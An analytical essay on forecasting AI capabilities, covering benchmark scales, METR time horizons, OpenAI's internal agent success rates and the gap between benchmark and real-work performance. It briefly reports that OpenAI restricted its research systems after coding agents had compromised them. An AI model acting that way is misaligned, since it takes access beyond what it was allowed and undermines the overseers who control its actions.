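Researchers could check this by comparing the gaps between models on different benchmarks. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. Their log-odds are −1, 0 and 2, so the second gap is twice the first. If all benchmarks follow logistic curves on one scale, the second gap in log-odds must also be twice the first on every other benchmark, as with scores of 12%, 18% and 38%. If the middle model scored 27% instead of 18%, the second gap would be half the first, and the two benchmarks could not both fit the same scale unless noise or a difference in skills explained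 the result.

However, the data are too noisy to settle such cases, and a cut-off straight line fits them about as well as the logistic curve. Chess had enough games to settle a similar question. Its rating system switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players were winning more often than the normal curve predicted.

There is also little reason to expect the logistic form to be exactly true. A benchmark's curve depends largely on how its designers spread the difficulty of the tasks, and they don't choose that spread to fit an equation. In the extreme case, where a model always solves tasks below its level and always fails those above it, the results give only the order of the levels, not the distances between them. The ten invented tasks used earlier to explain the S-curve had thresholds from 119 to 161. If those thresholds were renumbered from 1 to 10, and the models'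 levels to match, every model would still pass and fail the same tasks.

*Artificiality's First Exam* describes this dispute in educational testing. Some researchers hold that a difference in log-odds is meaningful in itself. Others reply that any order-preserving change to the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model, provided the curves change to match. Both can be right, because a gap in log-odds measures the tendency to answer such questions correctly, but that tendency needn't be proportional to mathematical or programming ability.

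### Human time as an outside unit

Working time avoids this difficulty because it has a real unit, the hour, and a real zero. The statement "This model completes half of the four-hour tasks in this suite" is therefore meaningful without any theory of capability.

Treating hours as amounts of capability leads to odd results. Lewis estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the step between them was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this result, but it also turns the exponential into a straight line. Measuring tasks by time does not require either scale.

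Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come from people more than from AI, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A maths student might take an hour to answer a question that would take a beginner weeks of study, but that doesn't make the student hundreds of times as intelligent. A task's length also depends on who does it. METR found that its own staff were about ten times as fast as outside programmers on some tasks taken from its code. Nguyen and Fithian found that even equal multiples of human time don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty for AI.

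### Judging a scale by its forecasts

A forecaster may not need the scale's units to represent equal amounts of capability, as long as tasks keep becoming solvable on the dates that a straight line predicts. This defence has some force for the ECI, because Ho and colleagues left dates out of the equation and so could not have chosen the spacing to make the trend straight.

The three lines fitted to the record models can be tested in this way. For mid-October 2026, after the last of those models, they predict a best score of 165 (stretched), 167 (ECI) and 170 (compressed), all in ECI points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 that month. The compressed scale's prediction was the furthest off, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for the earlier Claude Fable 5 extends about three points either way, so this one result is only weak evidence against the compressed scale and doesn't distinguish between the other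 two. For the end of 2027, the predictions are 177, 184 and 206, which are far enough apart to distinguish the three scales if new benchmarks can still measure models at that level.

This seems the most useful reply for forecasting. Success would justify using the ECI to predict dates, but it would not show that the models had gained equal amounts of intelligence each year, which people often want to conclude. Scientists eventually developed a theory of temperature that explained why one thermometer was better than another. Lewis allows that AI might get a similar theory, but sees few outside reference points from which to start.

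### What a change of scale leaves alone

An order-preserving change of scale doesn't change rankings, the order in which tasks become solvable, or the dates when one model passes another's score. In Epoch AI's table, for example, GLM-5.1 was the first model from a Chinese company to pass GPT-5's score, eight months after GPT-5. That lag is in months, so measuring it doesn't require a unit of capability.

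Some comparisons of speed also hold whatever the units, provided they concern the same level of the scale. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among others. The two groups overlapped near 137.6, the score of GPT-4.5, which was the last of the non-reasoning models and close to where the reasoning models had started with o1-mini. If both slopes hold near that level, any smooth change of scale multiplies them by the same factor, so reasoning models still improve more than twice as fast. A skewed mix of tests could still mislead, since it changes the rankings themselves. The claim that one group of models sped up as it climbed from 140 to 160 does depend on the units, because it compares different parts of the scale.

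Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale. Scores of 10, 100, 10,000 and 100,000,000 in successive years grow faster than any exponential. Their base-10 logarithms are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth, and the base-2 logarithms of those are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear. Ord shows that one kind of explosive growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, still does so after taking logarithms. But even this kind can disappear on a scale with a ceiling. For example, a time horizon could in theory become infinite, but this would only mean that the model had reached 100% reliability on that kind of task.

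Long extrapolations are the most prone to error, because both the scale and the shape of the curve are uncertain. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models progress as the product of better base models and better reasoning. The resulting curve broadly matches METR's data, but its exponential growth ends if breakthroughs stop. Forecasters can at least measure the uncertainty due to the scale by repeating the calculation on a stretched and a compressed version of it. In the example above, the dates from the two versions differ by six months for ECI 170 and by more than three and a half years for ECI 200.

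## Why benchmark progress can run ahead of real work

Even a capability score with a perfect scale would cover only the tasks that someone had turned into a test. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how often AI completes their own staff's work. On that work, the models succeed reliably only at much shorter tasks than their benchmark results suggest.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

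OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* covers work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents, AI models that write and run code over many steps. From March to October, the share of tasks the agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The rates differ widely between kinds of work, which these averages don't show. Three of the rates below come from OpenAI, and the other two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

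| Task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

The top and bottom rates differ by 2.4 in log-odds. The log-odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by about 1.05 in seven months, so at that pace the difference equals about 16 months of progress. Success rates vary less across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

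Agents did worst on serving code, even though engineers can test it for speed and correctness, and did well on technical questions, whose answers are harder to score automatically. The common explanation for such differences, that agents do better when a program can easily check the result, therefore doesn't fit this table well.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. OpenAI's data gave a lower figure, which Naam raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

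To estimate horizons on the benchmark, Naam used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon on METR's tasks doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. Those estimates look reasonable, since his version of METR's chart already has Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. He estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario was off by more than a factor of 100.

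The 33-fold gap in time horizon is so large partly because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, as METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, a model with an 80% horizon of nine hours should complete about 97% of 16-minute tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 80%, after Naam's adjustment. The gap looks smaller when expressed as success rates, but failing one task in five instead of one in 33 makes a big difference to anyone relying on the agent.

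### How long the tasks really are

METR timed people on many of its tasks, whereas OpenAI used estimates of how long a person would take. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how it produced its first figures. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably inflated the success rate, because clear outcomes are more common in well-defined work.

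The estimates also depend on who is assumed to be doing the task. METR's times are closer to those of a skilled outsider than to those of an employee who knows the code. Naam accepts that this difference could explain up to a tenfold gap. If it explains the full tenfold, the remaining gap would be about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google, or six to seven months of progress at METR's pace. Tenfold is the top of the range, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

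Another correction, counting the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, would widen the gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that this lengthens the models' horizons by 28–47%, which would raise Naam's factor of 33 to between 42 and 49.

Real requests may also be impossible to fulfil. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but a researcher may ask for a fix to a bug that lies in somebody else's system. The next table shows the effect of impossible tasks on a hypothetical model with a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of four hours on possible tasks.

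| Share of requests that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 hours | 24 min |
| 10% | 2.8 hours | 7.5 min |
| 15% | 2.2 hours | 2.4 min |
| 20% | 1.7 hours | none |

If a tenth of the requests are impossible, the 80% horizon shrinks by two-thirds, while the 50% horizon shrinks by less than a third. Naam's adjustment is therefore necessary, but the results depend heavily on its size. He says his overall conclusions hold despite this uncertainty.

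A comparison at 50% success is less sensitive to this problem. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures, using the middle of each range of task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's new tasks, about 12 times as long. The difference between insiders and outsiders could explain most of that gap.

### Which tasks people delegate

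A benchmark's tasks are fixed, but researchers choose which tasks to give agents and change those choices as agents improve. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers used agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code in January 2026. By August, they were using agents noticeably more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two tasks with the highest success rates in the table.

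A change in which tasks researchers delegate can raise the average success rate without any improvement in the models. Suppose that researchers delegate only monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and serving code, with a 25% success rate. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of requests, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise since March.

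The bias can also understate progress. OpenAI's researchers have been delegating longer and more high-level tasks, and people who trust an agent more will probably also give it harder problems of the same length. Its success rate could then stay flat while its ability rose. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

### A fixed delay or a slower trend

Forecasters need to know whether AI's performance on real work trails its benchmark performance by a constant delay or falls further behind. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. If that delay is constant, AI should match its autumn 2026 benchmark performance on real work in spring 2028. But if the horizon for real work doubles half as fast as the benchmark horizon, the gap will grow to more than 300-fold within two years.

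Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. The success rates for March and October allow a rough check. Fitting a logistic curve to the two figures for each month gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

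Models' time horizon on real work falls behind METR's trend only slowly at 50% success, but it hardly grows at 80%, as Naam says. Impossible and ambiguous requests could explain the difference, since even better models can't complete an impossible task, and such tasks lower the 80% horizon most.

The lower row is very sensitive to small changes in the success rates, however. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have been under six minutes that month, and its doubling time would have been about 4.5 months. Two figures for each date can't support a firm conclusion about tasks much shorter than the ones they cover. Naam worked from OpenAI's fuller charts, but his comparison covers only four months, in which METR's trend implies little more than one doubling. OpenAI also restricted its research systems in July, after agents had compromised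 them, and limited where staff could run its Astra model from August. These restrictions may have held back the agents in the same months.

Data on computer use give some support for a fixed delay. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were much shorter than METR's headline figures but growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. The evidence so far is consistent with a delay, perhaps a slowly growing one, at a 50% success rate, but it doesn't show what is happening at higher reliability.

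### Work that is hard to check

The strongest reason to expect a growing gap is the way companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. This works best on tasks that a program can check quickly. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it measured was in mathematics and programming, which have many such tasks and which companies had deliberately targeted. According to Infobae, METR had a similar reservation about its study of Anthropic, because an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the real improvement.

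In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) describes an industry that builds practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He infers that models still generalise poorly, since companies would otherwise have no reason to pay for so much specific training. He partly accepts the reply that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. The spending is therefore weaker evidence of poor generalisation than it first seems.

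In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

In December 2025, eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reported that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science problems but 25% on open-ended research tasks. The research tasks may simply have been harder, though. Showing that open-endedness causes the failures would require comparing checkable and open-ended tasks that people find equally difficult.

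According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update included a judgement task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills matter for automating AI research, where someone has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether an argument is sound.

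But performance on these tasks is improving too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can presumably pass that bar and still be of no use to METR. The ratings also have no units, so they can't show whether judgement is improving more slowly than programming. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

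Mertens and colleagues found a "rising tide" in office work, which is further evidence against a standstill because people rather than programs judged the results. Longer tasks also reduced success much less there, with the log-odds falling about a fifth as much as on METR's tasks at a slope of 0.6. But the study covered only text-based tasks, so it is weaker evidence about work that depends on colleagues, meetings or long projects.

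At OpenAI, people still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These are the recollections of a few staff, but they suggest that AI has started to contribute to the open-ended part of the work in at least one area.

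Testing such judgement is difficult because experts may disagree about the right answer. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that scores on TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark of judgement in AI safety research, have been falling over time when a shortcut to the answers is removed, and some are now below chance. A model with no judgement would score about as well as guessing, so a lower score means that the model consistently prefers the answers marked wrong. Zvi suggests that the newer models may have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the answers.

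### Which features predict failure

If AI models struggle with tasks because they are hard to check, they should do worse on those tasks than length alone predicts. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An analysis of METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks tested this and similar explanations.

GPT-5.4 examined each task in its working environment and rated it on about 25 features, most of them yes-or-no. These included whether an agent could check its own score with little effort, whether the task resembled common training material and whether it needed new ideas. For each task, the analysis then took the average success rate of four models and subtracted the rate their time-horizon curves predicted. A negative result meant the task was harder for AI than expected for its length.

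Almost none of the features explained these differences. One of the three that had seemed most promising had the opposite of the expected effect. The only feature with a statistically significant effect in the expected direction was whether an agent could solve the task by combining known approaches, and it was barely significant on one of the measures.

This is weak evidence against Greenblatt's idea, because every task in METR's suite has an automatic score. A study of only checkable tasks provides little evidence about uncheckable ones, just as a study of only professional basketball players would understate how much height matters in the sport. The result does suggest that forecasters can't yet correct a benchmark forecast by going through a list of task features.

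### Success half the time

Marcus's objection is about reliability. When METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 16 hours in May 2026, he pointed out that this was for a 50% success rate. He considers that threshold arbitrary and thinks it doesn't show whether a model is reliable. He regards reliability as the main problem with generative AI. He also notes the lack of data for success rates of 95% or 99%.

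Those higher figures depend almost entirely on the curve one assumes. The table compares METR's logistic curve, with a slope of 0.6, to the half-life model, in which every minute of a task carries the same risk of failure. Both start from the best public models' 50% horizon of 27 hours. The delay is the time until models reach the stated success rate on a 27-hour task, if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape.

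| Success rate | Horizon, logistic | Delay, logistic | Horizon, half-life | Delay, half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7 hours | 12 months | 8.7 hours | 6 months |
| 95% | 12 min | 26 months | 2.0 hours | 14 months |
| 99% | 46 seconds | 40 months | 23 min | 22 months |

Marcus is right that a 50% horizon of 27 hours doesn't imply reliable work on tasks anywhere near that long. The table also shows that his objection is more about the timing of progress than its direction. Even the slower curve reaches 99% success in a little over three years, although impossible requests and faulty tools could keep real success below that level indefinitely.

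*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, shows that models are unreliable on much easier material. The best models scored about 97% on a single try but 86% when they had to be right every time, which is what five independent tries at 97% each would produce. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail, and forecasts built on those benchmarks have the same problem.

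How much reliability a job needs depends on the cost of checking. Suppose that a person checks every result and redoes the failures, and let c be the checking time as a share of the time needed to do the task oneself. With a success rate of p, the person's expected time is:

time = c + (1 − p)

If the agent's success rate p is 50% and checking takes a tenth of the original time, as it might for code with good tests, the person saves 40% of that time. If checking takes 60% of the original time, as it might for a legal argument or a research plan, the same agent makes the work 10% slower. The formula assumes that the checker catches every error, but TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished and still need substantial correction.

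### From tasks to jobs

OpenAI created GDPval, a benchmark of professional work products, to bring testing closer to real jobs. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI attributed this gap to the need for benchmarks to be quick to run and score, which favours tidy tasks with a clear end.

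As an alternative, an Epoch AI writer gave agents three pieces of his own work. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the numbers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still needed a complete rewrite after about forty comments. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a publishing system but invented the footnotes. The best models of December 2026 are much stronger, so these failures are out of date as a record of what AI can do, but the forecasts he made at the time are still open:

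| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write the article | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | mid-2028 |

He expected the website to come first, although he finds writing articles easier himself. One reason is that companies can measure progress in code more easily than in prose. Another is that the wage bill for software engineers is roughly nine times that for writers. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writers on around $70,000.

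Even if AI succeeded at all three tasks, it would not replace him, because he would move to whatever AI couldn't yet do. If AI became better than Epoch AI's staff at preparing questions for a podcast, they would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. AI's score on a benchmark of podcast questions could then rise from 0% to 100% while the podcast still needed its hosts.
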